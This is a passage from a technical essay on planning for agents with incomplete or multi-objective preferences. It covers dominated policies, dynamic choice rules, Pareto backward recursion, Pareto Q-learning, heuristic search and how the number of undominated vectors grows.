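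The dispute over gambles with unranked prizes applies here too. Francis and Gustafsson reject a principle they call Statewise Maximality, under which the agent may take the small prizes because neither is worse than the prize it passes up. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a standard that conflicts with judging gambles only by their probability of yielding each prize.

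This disagreement matters most for choices that an agent makes only once. If the coin comes up heads once and tails once, the small prizes add up to (1, 1) and the large ones to (10, 10), so the guarantee that Statewise Maximality relies on no longer holds. Over ten flips, the small prizes leave the agent worse off on both objectives in 1,022 of the 1,024 possible sequences, all except the two in which it visits only X or only Y. An agent that plans over a long horizon usually faces many chance events whose rewards add up, so both views give it reason to avoid the dominated policy.

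### Acceptable plans

To avoid these losses, an agent needs a standard of acceptability for plans as well as single options. Bradley (2015) compares three such standards in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. *Optimality* requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, which is too strict because it leaves the agent with no acceptable choice between A and B. *Maximality* requires only that no alternative is better. *Strong maximality* also rules out any option linked by a chain of indifference to one that is worse than some alternative.

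Bradley illustrates the difference between maximality and strong maximality with a teacher who has only rough marks for three students. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and roughly level with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann higher. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse in English, and the teacher ranks them as equal, whereas a Pareto agent would leave them unranked. Ann's and Carol's marks overlap in both subjects, so the teacher doesn't rank them against each other. Maximality accepts both Ann and Carol. Strong maximality rejects Bob because Ann is better, and then Carol because she is equal to Bob.

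The teacher's ranking isn't transitive. If it were, Ann would be better than Carol, because Ann is better than Bob and Bob is equal to Carol. Maximality would then reject Carol as well. Bradley proves that when preferences are transitive, the two standards accept exactly the same options. Pareto dominance is transitive. Two policies are equal only when they have the same value vector, so any policy that dominates one also dominates the other. A Pareto agent's strongly maximal plans are therefore the undominated policies.

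Neither maximality nor strong maximality satisfies what Bradley calls *Set Expansion*, which requires that if two options are both acceptable from a menu, then when the menu grows, either both stay acceptable or neither does. In the trading example, B and A− are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding A rules out A− and not B. What the agent should do after the first swap therefore depends on an option it no longer has, which is why it can go wrong if it considers only the options that remain.

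### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of applying a standard of acceptability to a series of choices. At every step, a *naive* agent selects an acceptable plan from those still available and takes that plan's first action. It need not keep to the plan it selected earlier. In the trading example, it might start with the plan of swapping once, since swapping twice is dominated. After the swap, however, only B and A− remain, and it may change its plan and take A−, which completes the dominated plan it ruled out at the start.

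A *sophisticated* agent works backwards, predicting its later choices and planning around them. This is difficult when it may later choose either of two unranked options. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed splitting such a problem into several versions, one for each possible later choice, and then comparing their solutions. If the trading agent will keep B, it may either keep A or trade it for B. If it will trade B for A−, it should keep A. No solution ends with A−, so splitting works here. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that splitting doesn't always work with strong maximality, because strong maximality violates Set Expansion and backward induction compares options locally.

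Edward McClennen's *resolute* agent selects a plan at the start, assuming it will follow through, and then does so even if it would otherwise choose differently later. If it plans to swap once, it doesn't swap again. It can't carry out a plan that was dominated at the start, because it would not have selected one.

Petersen offers naive and sophisticated agents a way to get the same protection. *Dynamic strong maximality* permits a plan at a given point if it passes two tests:

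- The rest of the plan is strongly maximal among the courses of action still available.
- The agent did not strictly prefer another acceptable plan to it at an earlier point.

After the first swap, taking A− passes the first test but fails the second, because keeping A would have been better. Keeping B passes both tests. The second test only narrows the choice among plans that are already acceptable, so the agent never has to act against its preferences to pass it.

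Petersen proves that, under certainty, a naive agent using this rule will accept a plan later exactly when it accepted that plan earlier. Such an agent can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. A sophisticated agent using the rule with splitting also reaches a strongly maximal outcome if its preferences are Suzumura consistent.

When there are chance events, the corresponding result for naive agents requires three assumptions. First, the agent must value a plan at a chance event by averaging over what might follow, separately for each of its utility functions. Second, its ranking of continuations must stay the same as it moves through the problem. Third, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A multi-objective Markov decision process meets all three assumptions, since value vectors are averages, the rewards are fixed, and the transition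 probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The third assumption fails in puzzles where a predictor sets up the agent's options based on a forecast of its choice. Sophisticated agents using the rule don't need that assumption.

### Does the agent have to commit?

The coin-flip example shows that, despite these results, a naive agent that reconsiders at every step avoids dominated policies only in a restricted sense. Suppose the coin sends the agent to X. The plan of taking (0, 1) there and (1, 0) at Y fails the second test, because the policy worth (5, 5) was better from the start. But the agent can still take (0, 1) at X, because the plan of taking (0, 1) at X and (0, 10) at Y passes both tests. If the coin had sent the agent to Y, it could have taken (1, 0) as part of the plan that takes (10, 0) at X.

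An agent that selects a new plan at each state can therefore follow the one dominated policy even though each of its actions belongs to a permitted plan. This doesn't contradict Petersen's result, which is about whole plans. It would if "plan" meant only the actions still to come, since (0, 1) is acceptable at X even when it is part of a plan that was unacceptable at the start. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* emphasises that the agent selects plans rather than outcomes, but it also describes the naive agent as free to re-evaluate its plans continually. Where chance is involved, that freedom must be limited.

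Under certainty, a plan consists only of the agent's past and future actions, so the agent can run the second test by remembering what was available earlier. But in the coin-flip example, a plan also includes what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent can't learn this from anything at X. It must either have decided this beforehand and stuck to its decision, or use a method that would give compatible choices after either outcome.

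So the agent must commit to one plan, or do something equivalent, but the commitment is mild. It never requires the agent to choose an option that is dominated by another available at that point. If a policy prescribed such an option in a state the agent might reach, switching to the better option would improve the whole policy, so the original policy would be dominated. Resolute choice in McClennen's full sense can require an agent to act against its current preferences. Here the agent only has to let an earlier decision settle choices that its preferences leave open. Giving both objectives equal weight at X and at Y would also avoid a dominated plan, since it leads to (10, 0) and (0, 10). A separate question is whether settling choices in this way gradually removes the agent's preferential gaps, an effect known as trammelling.

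Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, points out that incomplete preferences may conflict with consistency over time even in ordinary problems where preferences never change. In response, it characterises the most permissive choice rule of its kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

### Space Traders

A closely related problem arises in reinforcement learning, where programs learn policies by trial and error. A common method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state and chooses the action with the best estimate. With several objectives, the estimates become vectors, and the program needs a rule for choosing between them. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) test this approach in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, using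 Space Traders, a small benchmark from earlier work by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley.

A ship takes goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg, it can fly indirectly, fly directly or teleport.

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 100% | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 90% | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 85% | 0 |
| Back | Indirect | 100% | 10 |
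| Back | Direct | 90% | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleport | 85% | 0 |

The mission has two objectives, to complete the round trip and to save time, and there are nine policies. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

| Out | Back | Chance of completion | Average time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 | undominated |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 | dominated |
| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12 | dominated |
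| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 | undominated |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.61 | dominated |
| Direct | Teleport | 76.5% | 5.5 | undominated |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 | undominated |
| Teleport | Direct | 76.5% | 6.715 | dominated |
| Teleport | Teleport | 72.25% | 0 | undominated |

The goal is to find the fastest policy that completes the trip at least 88% of the time. The best choice is to fly out directly and return indirectly, with a 90% chance of completion and an average time of 14.5.

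Choosing step by step gives a different answer. On the way back, the direct flight is the fastest one with a success rate of at least 88%. If the ship returns directly, only an indirect flight out keeps the overall rate above 88%. The resulting plan, an indirect flight out and a direct flight back, has the same 90% chance of completion but takes 19.9 units of time. The risk of a direct flight is better taken on the way out. Compared with two indirect flights, flying back directly saves only 2.1 units of time, whereas flying out directly saves 7.5, partly because a ship that fails on the way out doesn't need time to return.

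The mistake here arises because applying the 88% rule to a single leg gives a different result from applying it to the whole trip. Incomplete preferences don't cause it, since the rule can rank any two value vectors. But an agent with a preferential gap between speed and safety could make the same mistake, because at the second planet neither the indirect flight nor the teleporter dominates the direct flight.

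Dynamic strong maximality would prevent that agent from making it. All three policies with a direct return flight are dominated, so the agent would reject that flight no matter how it had arrived. It would need to remember only its outward route and the policies available at the start. Unlike at X and Y, it wouldn't need to remember a commitment, because the ship has no further choices to make in the branches where it fails.

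The baseline program has a kind of memory because it adds the expected rewards of earlier steps to its description of the current state. Ding and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because it covers only the path the program has followed. The right action can also depend on the rewards along all the other paths and on how likely each of them is. They also tried redesigning the rewards, giving the program statistics about its overall performance, and using "options", a form of commitment that fixes the program's actions over several steps. They ran twenty trials of each approach, with 20,000 practice missions per trial, and all of the approaches showed limitations.

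Noise in the estimates strongly affected whether the programs settled on a good policy. With a single reward, a small error makes little difference, because an action that wrongly looks best must be nearly as good as the best one. With a threshold, overestimating an 85% success rate by three percentage points makes an unacceptable route look acceptable. A small error can also hide Pareto dominance. If the completion rate of the 19.9-unit policy is estimated at 90.1% instead of 90%, that policy looks undominated, although it is 5.4 units slower than the best policy with a 90% rate.

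### When working backwards is safe

Step-by-step choice fails in these examples because the agent discards or mixes options too early. Backward induction may still work, because it can keep several plans at each step instead of choosing one. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) studies when the method is reliable for a wide range of choice rules, including rules that leave options unranked.

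They distinguish between two kinds of solution. A *normal form* solution is a set of complete plans, and the agent selects one to follow. An *extensive form* solution is a set of permitted options at each decision point, and the agent chooses among them on arrival. Converting plans into permitted options can lose information. In one of their examples, two good plans make opposite choices at two decision points. Permitting every option that appears in either plan also permits the two bad combinations. In the coin-flip example, the three undominated policies together use all four options, so a list of permitted options also permits the dominated policy. A planner that works with Pareto dominance should therefore store complete plans rather than lists of permitted options.

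Huntley and Troffaes call a solution *subtree perfect* if the agent would solve each later part of the problem the same way even if that part were the whole problem. They prove that a choice rule guarantees this only if it ranks all options, allowing ties, and meets two other conditions. A choice rule based on incomplete preferences therefore can't guarantee this. Subtree perfection fails in the trading example, where B and A− are both acceptable if the second decision is considered separately, but only B is part of an acceptable plan for the whole problem.

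However, they also find that backward induction can work without subtree perfectness. It requires the weaker property that every plan acceptable for the whole problem remains acceptable when any later part of the problem is considered separately. Some plans that are acceptable in the later part may still be unacceptable overall. The trading example has this property. Working backwards, the planner keeps both B and A−, adds A when it reaches the first decision, and only then discards A−.

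Suppose one continuation Pareto-dominates another in a later part of the problem that the agent has a positive probability of reaching. Replacing the worse continuation then raises the value of the whole policy on at least one objective and lowers it on none. The planner can therefore discard dominated continuations without losing any undominated policy. It can also still identify every dominated policy among those that remain. If a remaining policy was dominated by one that used a discarded continuation, then by transitivity it is also dominated by a policy that uses a better, retained continuation instead.

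The 88% rule in Space Traders lacks the weaker property. It discards the indirect return flight at the second planet, even though the best policy for the whole trip uses it. A Pareto planner keeps all three return flights, since none dominates another, and combines them with the three outbound flights. It then discards four of the nine policies and still has the best one. However, it has to pass a set of value vectors backwards from each state, whereas a planner with one reward passes back a single number.

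## Computing every undominated policy by backward recursion

In *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), D. J. White gave a general method for working backwards with sets of value vectors. Write $\mathcal V_n(s)$ for the set of undominated value vectors from state $s$ with $n$ decisions left, and let $\mathcal V_0(s)$ contain only the zero vector. Then

$$\mathcal V_n(s)=\mathrm{ND}\Big(\bigcup_{a}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\;:\;v_{s'}\in\mathcal V_{n-1}(s')\ \text{for each } s'\Big\}\Big),$$

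where $R(s,a)$ is now a list of rewards and ND deletes every dominated vector. For each action, the planner picks one vector from the set of each state that could come next, averages them using the transition probabilities, discounts the average and adds the immediate reward. It does this for every possible selection, pools the results over all the actions, and deletes the dominated ones. With one reward, each set has a single member and the formula reduces to value iteration.

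In the reservoir example, a full reservoir with one decision left has the undominated set {(2.4, 0.8), (0.8, 2.4)}, because holding the water back yields (0, 0), which is dominated. A low reservoir has only (0, 0). One decision earlier, three actions and two continuations give six candidates, of which four are undominated. The planner does not have to evaluate the three policies that hold the water back at the second decision.

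### One backup

Planners call one application of this formula to one state a *backup*. Suppose a state offers three actions and there is no discounting. The first action gives no immediate reward and leads with probability 1/2 each to a state with the set {(4, 0), (0, 4)} or one with the set {(2, 1), (1, 2)}. The other two yield (2, 2) and (1, 2) with certainty.

| Action | Vector pursued in the first state | Vector pursued in the second state | Value | Status |
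|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0.5) | undominated |
| Gamble | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 1) | undominated |
| Gamble | (0, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 2.5) | undominated |
| Gamble | (0, 4) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 3) | undominated |
| First sure action | – | – | (2, 2) | undominated |
| Second sure action | – | – | (1, 2) | dominated by (2, 2) |

The planner passes the five surviving vectors back to earlier states and must record the choices that produce each one. The vector (2.5, 1), for example, comes from taking the gamble and then pursuing (4, 0) if it leads to the first state or (1, 2) if it leads to the second. Without this record, the planner would find the attainable totals but not the policies that achieve them.

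Deleting (1, 2) loses no undominated policy, because an agent that would have collected it can switch to (2, 2). This depends on the agent being free to switch whenever it arrives in this state.

The gamble takes the most computation, because an action that can lead to $m$ states with $k$ vectors each has $k^m$ selections to evaluate. Five possible next states with ten vectors each give 100,000 selections for a single action, where a planner with one reward has only one. The planner can avoid some of this work by combining the sets one state at a time and deleting dominated partial sums as it goes, since adding the same vector to two partial sums doesn't change whether one dominates the other. *Improved Dominance Filtering for Unions and Minkowski Sums of Pareto Sets* (2025) is about speeding up this kind of deletion, both for pooled sets and for sums of sets. But deletion helps only if something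 is dominated, and none of the gamble's four vectors is. If every action is deterministic, each leads to only one next state, so there are no sets to combine across states.

### The same state, different continuations

White took the recursion to give the values of *Markov policies*, which choose an action using only the current state and the number of decisions left. This is correct with one reward, but Mifrani (2023) showed in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* that it can fail with several. Mifrani's example has two states, two actions in each, and three decisions followed by a final reward. A full search of the 64 Markov policies finds six undominated vectors, while the recursion returns thirteen.

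One of the extra vectors, starting from the first state, is (30.0, −7.8). To get it, the agent takes the first action at the first two decisions, whichever state it is in. If it is in the first state at the last decision, its choice depends on its previous state. If it came from the first state, it takes the first action, worth (11.75, −4.75) from there on. If it came from the second state, it takes the second action, worth (9.5, 5.5). No Markov policy can do this, because the current state and the number of decisions left are the same in both cases.

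In a smaller example, a fair coin sends the agent to P or Q, and both lead to R, where it can collect (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1.9, 1.9). An agent that remembers the coin can take (4, 0) after heads and (0, 4) after tails, for an average of (2, 2). A deterministic Markov policy has to make the same choice at R after heads and tails, so it can attain only the three original vectors. The recursion therefore gives the wrong list for these policies. It includes vectors they can't attain, such as (2, 2), and deletes (1.9, 1.9), which none of them dominates.

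Mifrani proves that the recursion is correct if policies may depend on which states the agent has visited. The two-state problem has 16,384 such policies, and searching all of them gives exactly the same thirteen vectors. The recursion is also correct for Markov policies if there are at most two decisions or if all transitions are deterministic. When Mifrani made the transitions in the counterexample deterministic, the recursion and the search of Markov policies both gave the same four vectors.

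The agent only needs to remember the vector it is pursuing, not its whole history. If it starts out pursuing (2, 2), it follows the planner's record and pursues (4, 0) after heads and (0, 4) after tails. At R, it acts on whichever of these it is pursuing. An agent needs this same commitment to avoid the dominated policy at X and Y.

An agent with a single reward never needs this memory. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't need it either if any undominated policy will do, since it can take (4, 0) at R every time. It needs the memory to be able to choose from the full list.

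People who want Markov policies need another method. *Linear Programming for Finite-Horizon Vector-Valued Markov Decision Processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) describes each policy by the probability that the agent is in each state and takes each action at each decision. The expected totals are linear functions of these probabilities, and the possible combinations of probabilities form a polyhedron, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic Markov policies. The algorithm moves from one undominated corner to the next until it has found them all. It also compares each corner with randomised policies. In the smaller example it would reject (1.9, 1.9), because flipping a coin at R between (4, 0) and (0, 4) averages (2, 2). *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP* describes a package for the R language that offers both the corrected recursion and this linear program.

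### Problems without a last step

In a discounted problem with one reward and finitely many states and actions, some best policy is *stationary*, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. With several rewards, an agent may have to vary its actions over time. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020) gives an example with a single state, where the agent collects (1, 0) or (0, 1) at every step and the discount factor is 1/2. The two stationary policies have values (2, 0) and (0, 2), while alternating between the actions, starting with (1, 0), has value (4/3, 2/3). The entries of every policy's value vector add up to 2, so no policy dominates another, and an agent restricted to stationary policies would miss all the undominated values between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

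An agent that needs only one undominated policy can still use a stationary one. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP* notes that a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has at least one stationary policy that is undominated from every starting state. In the package's two-state example, one state has two actions and the other has three, and three of the six stationary policies meet this condition.

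A planner can run only finitely many rounds of the recursion, and this causes a subtler problem. Mandow and colleagues point out that one policy may dominate another over the infinite horizon even though it doesn't do so over any finite number of steps. To see how, keep the discount factor at 1/2 and compare two policies. The first collects (0, 1) immediately and nothing afterwards. The second collects (1, 1/2) immediately and (0, 1/2) at every later step. After $n$ steps their totals are

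$$(0,\,1)\quad\text{and}\quad(1,\;1-2^{-n}),$$

so the first policy is still slightly ahead on the second objective. Over the infinite horizon the second policy is worth (1, 1) and dominates. However long the planner runs, the first policy stays on its list, and an agent that picks it gives up a whole unit of the first reward for nothing.

With one reward, stopping early can lose at most the discounted value of the future, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A Pareto planner could limit its loss in a similar way by ignoring any advantage small enough for later steps to cancel. In this example, it would soon delete the first policy. But the same tolerance might also delete policies whose small advantages are real.

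With one reward, Bellman's equation for a discounted problem without a last step has exactly one solution. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) study a version for the set of all values that randomised Markov policies can attain, before any are deleted. This version has more than one solution, including the empty set, and the correct set is the largest. A calculation may therefore end with a set that satisfies the equation but omits some attainable values.

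They also show that an agent can't always choose a vector separately for each starting state. In their example, each step causes a loss of one unit on one of two objectives, and the agent chooses which. From any starting state, it can take all its losses on the first objective or all on the second. But no single Markov policy takes them all on the first when it starts in one state and all on the second when it starts in the other, because after a step or two the agent may be in the same state either way. An agent that remembers where it started can do this.

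### Networks without loops and stationary policies

Two variants of the recursion avoid some of these difficulties by covering fewer problems or fewer policies. In the older one, Hans Daellenbach and Cornelis De Kluyver showed in 1980 that backward induction with sets of vectors works in networks without loops. Because no route returns to a state it has left, the planner can process each state once, after all the states that could follow it. Mandow and colleagues extend the idea to problems with chance. They propose using it to get exact answers for a simulated submarine that searches a grid for treasure and can move only right or down. Where both moves are possible, the submarine goes the chosen way 80% of the time and the other way 20%. Any finite-horizon problem is also free of loops if the state includes the number of decisions left.

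CON-MODP, an algorithm from 2007, finds stationary policies for discounted problems without a last step in which every action has a certain result. In the single-state example, suppose the planner already knows that always collecting (1, 0) is worth (2, 0). An ordinary backup would put one step of (0, 1) in front of it and get

$$(0,1)+\tfrac12(2,0)=(1,1).$$

This is the value of a policy that takes one action on its first visit to the state and the other on every later visit. CON-MODP detects the inconsistency, makes the policy take the new action on every visit, and evaluates it again, which gives (0, 2). The algorithm ends with (2, 0) and (0, 2). The agent can then act without tracking time or remembering its history, but it can no longer achieve (1, 1) or any other compromise.

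### Learning the sets by trial and error

White's recursion takes the rewards and transition probabilities as inputs. If they are unknown, a program can estimate them from experience and then run the recursion on the estimates. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, instead learn the sets directly with a method called Pareto Q-learning.

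Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate for an action a little towards every new result. With a set of vectors, it isn't clear which of them a new result should move. Pareto Q-learning gets around this by storing two things separately for each state and action. One is the average immediate reward $\bar R(s,a)$, which is a single vector and easy to update. The other is the set $N(s,a)$ of undominated vectors that the program currently thinks it can get from the next state on. It combines them only when it needs to compare actions:

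$$Q(s,a)=\{\bar R(s,a)+\gamma v : v\in N(s,a)\}.$$

To carry out a policy, someone picks a target vector from the set at the starting state. The program then looks for an action $a$ and a stored vector $v$ for which $\bar R(s,a)+\gamma v$ equals the target. It takes that action, and $v$ becomes the new target. For example, if the target is (5, 3) and there is no discounting, an action that has reward (1, 0) and (4, 3) in its stored set is a match, so the program takes it and the target becomes (4, 3). While the estimates are still changing, there may be no exact match, and the program uses the closest one.

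Choosing the closest match works well when every action has only one possible result, but it can go badly wrong after a chance event. At the start of the coin-flip example with X and Y, the best balanced target is (5, 5). At X, the vector (0, 1) is closer to that target than (10, 0) is, and at Y, (1, 0) is closer than (0, 10). A program that chose the nearest vector would therefore follow the one dominated policy. To avoid this, it has to store a separate target for each state that might come next, as in the record for (2.5, 1), and estimate how often each of those states occurs.

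### Searching without visiting every state

White's recursion updates every state, including those that no sensible policy would visit. In 2020, Mandow and colleagues said they knew of no practical application of the recursion to general problems. Heuristic search can examine far fewer states because it starts from the initial state with optimistic guesses about the rest of the problem and ignores any part that looks bad even on those guesses.

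Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2023), in *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, extended two established search methods to several objectives. They work with problems in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, so smaller numbers are better. The guess for each state is a set of vectors, and it counts as optimistic if every vector that the agent could really attain is matched or beaten by one in the guess. Their first algorithm, MOLAO*, repeats three steps:

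- It picks a state that it hasn't examined yet but that some promising action could lead to.
- It examines the state's actions and updates the sets of that state and of the earlier states that lead to it.
- It works out again which actions still contribute an undominated vector, and drops the rest.

The first algorithm stops when the promising actions no longer lead to any unexamined state except the goal. The second algorithm, MOLRTDP, simulates runs from the start, choosing at random among the promising actions and updating each state it passes through.

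With one cost, the search can follow a single promising action in each state, but with several costs it has to follow many, because each may contribute a different trade-off. It can drop an action only when every vector in the optimistic estimate for that action is dominated.

Goals also cause trouble when there are several costs. A van that idles at the depot forever takes infinite time but uses no fuel, so no delivery that burns fuel can dominate it. The recursion may never finish, and if it did, it would list idling as undominated. Planners with a single cost don't have to rule out such policies separately, because an infinite cost is worse than any finite one. Chen and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the cost of every policy that is sure to reach the goal, and remove any policy that exceeds it. An agent that gave every objective at least some minimum weight, as in the reply to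 the cake objection, would reject idling without knowing the limit.

Dead ends are easier to handle with several objectives. A single-cost planner can assign a large penalty to a dead end, such as a stranded car, but someone has to choose the penalty. Chen and colleagues instead add an action for giving up and count it as a separate cost, so each policy's value vector shows its probability of giving up without anyone having to decide how bad that is.

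They tested their planners on 610 problems, allowing 30 minutes, 4 gigabytes of memory and one processor core for each. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one of their planners solved it.

| Problem type | What the agent tries to keep low | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 4 × 4 grid | Time, fuel | 107 of 120 |
| Search and rescue, 5 × 5 grid | Time, fuel | 101 of 120 |
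| Stacking blocks that may explode | Actions, table repairs | 56 of 155 |
| The same, with a third objective | Actions, table repairs, block repairs | 52 of 155 |
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres | Actions, chance of giving up | 4 of 10 |
| Several agents visiting every location | Each agent's costs | 19 of 26 |
| The same, with a risk of flat tyres | Each agent's costs, chance of giving up | 5 of 24 |

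The best combination, MOLRTDP with one of the new heuristics, solved about 308 problems on average, or half of them. Both new algorithms did much better than value iteration. These experiments compared only multi-objective planners, so we can't tell how many of the unsolved problems would have been easy with a single objective.

The planners also solve a smaller task than listing every undominated policy, because they keep only the *convex coverage set*, which leaves out any vector that a lottery over other policies can match or beat. In the worked backup, this would cut the five survivors to three: (3, 0.5), (2, 2) and (0.5, 3). The vector (2.5, 1) drops out because an even lottery between the first two gives (2.5, 1.25). Three or four vectors were enough for the flat-tyre problems, although the number of deterministic policies grows doubly exponentially with the size of the map.

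The choice of optimistic guess made a large difference. A common shortcut is to find the lowest cost for each objective separately and combine these numbers into a single vector. In the reservoir, where more is better, the equivalent would be (3, 3), which no policy comes close to. For the agents visiting every location, the shortcut gives each agent a cost of zero, because any one of them could stay at home while the others made the visits. Chen and colleagues found that the best heuristics accounted for both trade-offs and chance, and that those accounting only for trade-offs solved more problems than those accounting only for chance.

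Later research has mostly addressed related problems. *Multi-Objective Search* (2025), a survey of the field, still cites Chen and colleagues as the recent work on heuristic search for problems with several objectives and random outcomes. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) covers problems where the agent minimises one cost and keeps the others within limits. *Parallelizing Multi-objective A\* Search* (Ahmadi, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2025) covers problems without randomness. Its method runs parallel searches that consider the objectives in different orders, with a speed-up proportional to the number of objectives.

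Some exact methods now do without White's recursion. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study problems that run forever, with policies judged by their average cost per step. If the agent may randomise, the undominated set is a surface made of flat pieces. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. In their application, estimating the state of a remote system, this structure is simple enough that they can find the whole undominated set without solving any Markov decision processes.

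## How the number of undominated policies grows

White's recursion passes a set of value vectors back from every state, so its running time depends on how large those sets become. Without chance, the sets can stay small over thousands of decisions, but with discounting or chance they can double at every decision. The growth is easiest to see with deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random.

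### Counting the candidates

A stationary policy picks one action in each state, so $S$ states with $A$ actions each give $A^S$ stationary policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* reports tests with 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, or between 3,125 and 5,764,801 stationary policies. The baseline method, which starts from all of these policies, soon became impractical even on problems this small.

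If the choice of action may also depend on the time, a policy assigns an action to each state at each of $T$ steps, so there are $A^{S\times T}$ policies. Mifrani's counterexample has $2^{2\times 3}=64$ policies.

The number rises much faster if the agent may respond to everything that has happened so far. Suppose each action has $b$ possible outcomes. A full contingency plan for $T$ decisions consists of an action and a separate plan for each outcome, so the number of plans is

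$$N_T=A\times (N_{T-1})^b,\qquad N_1=A.$$

With two actions and two outcomes, this gives 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 plans for one, two, three and four decisions, and more than two billion for five. For $T$ decisions the number is $N_T=2^{2^T-1}$, so the exponent grows exponentially. Mifrani's 16,384 policies with memory come from choosing one of the 128 three-decision plans for each of the two starting states, which gives $128^2$.

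These numbers do not measure how hard planning is. An agent with a single reward has the same candidates, and value iteration finds the best one without listing them. With several rewards, the planner's work depends on the number of distinct undominated value vectors, and many policies can share one vector, as turbines-then-hold and hold-then-turbines do in the reservoir. Roijers and colleagues point out that a planner needs to keep only one of several policies with the same value.

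### A world without chance

Mandow and colleagues prove that the number of undominated vectors stays manageable under four assumptions:

- Every run lasts at most $d$ steps.
- All rewards are integers within fixed limits, and the largest exceeds the smallest by $R$.
- Every action has a certain result.
- There is no discounting.

Each objective's total is then an integer between $d$ times the smallest reward and $d$ times the largest, which allows at most $Rd+1$ different totals. Now fix the totals on all but the last of the $q$ objectives. Many policies may share those totals, but only the highest total on the last objective can be undominated. There is therefore at most one undominated vector for each combination of the other $q-1$ totals:

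$$\text{number of undominated vectors}\ \le\ (Rd+1)^{q-1}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 10 and a thousand decisions, the limit is 10,001 vectors with two objectives and about 100 million with three.

The same limit applies to the set at every state. When transitions are deterministic, the planner does not have to combine sets across states, so with two objectives it handles at most $Rd+1$ times as many candidates as a planner with one reward. This factor may be large, but it grows only linearly with the horizon. An agent with incomplete preferences in a deterministic world could therefore list all its undominated options a thousand decisions ahead.

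Undominated policies can far outnumber their value vectors, as in an example adapted from Pierre Hansen's 1980 work. An agent moves along a chain of states and collects either (1, 0) or (0, 1) at each of $d$ steps, so it has $2^d$ policies. The two totals always add up to $d$, so all $2^d$ policies are undominated. But there are only $d+1$ value vectors, from $(d,0)$ to $(0,d)$. With three steps, eight policies share four vectors. With twenty, 1,048,576 policies share 21 vectors, and 184,756 of them have the value (10, 10).

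### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Mandow and colleagues then change the chain so that it breaks the assumptions.

| Version of the chain | Undominated vectors |
|---|---|
| Original | $d+1$ |
| Rewards double at each step | $2^d$ |
| Rewards halve at each step | $2^d$ |
| Discount factor of 1/2 | $2^d$ |
| Run ends with probability 1/2 after each decision | $2^d$ |
| No last step, with discounting or random endings | infinitely many |

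All these changes give each step a different weight, so that each set of choices produces a different total. If the rewards for three steps are 1, 2 and 4, the first total can be any integer from 0 to 7, and the second is 7 minus the first. The eight policies have eight different vectors because their first totals correspond to the eight three-digit binary numbers. No policy dominates another, because the two totals still have a fixed sum.

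Doubling rewards are rather artificial, since after thirty steps the last reward is more than 500 million times the first. Discounting is much more common, and the problem also arises with discount factors other than 1/2. With a factor of 0.9, two different policies could have the same first total only if 0.9 solved a polynomial equation whose coefficients were all −1, 0 or 1. No fraction strictly between 0 and 1 solves such an equation, so there are again $2^d$ vectors. A hundred decisions give about $10^{30}$ vectors, whose first totals all lie in a range less than 10 units wide. Almost all the gaps between neighboring totals are too small for anyone to care about, which is why rounding can help.

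A random ending has the same effect as discounting, because a later reward counts only if the run lasts long enough to reach it. The reservoir is an example if we assume it stays low once it has run low. Each release then has a one-in-four chance of leaving the operator with another choice, and $T$ decisions give $2^T$ undominated vectors. There are four in the two-decision table, and there would be eight with three decisions and over a million with twenty.

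Chance also matters when the run continues whatever happens. Suppose the agent in the original chain sees a fair coin flip after each decision and can base later choices on it. With four decisions, it has 32,768 contingency plans. There are eight possible sequences of flips before the last decision, each with probability 1/8, so every expected total is a multiple of 1/8 between 0 and 4. This allows 33 vectors, all of which occur, compared with five without the coin. For $T$ decisions, the number of vectors is $T\,2^{T-1}+1$. Ten decisions give 5,121 vectors and $2^{1023}$ plans.

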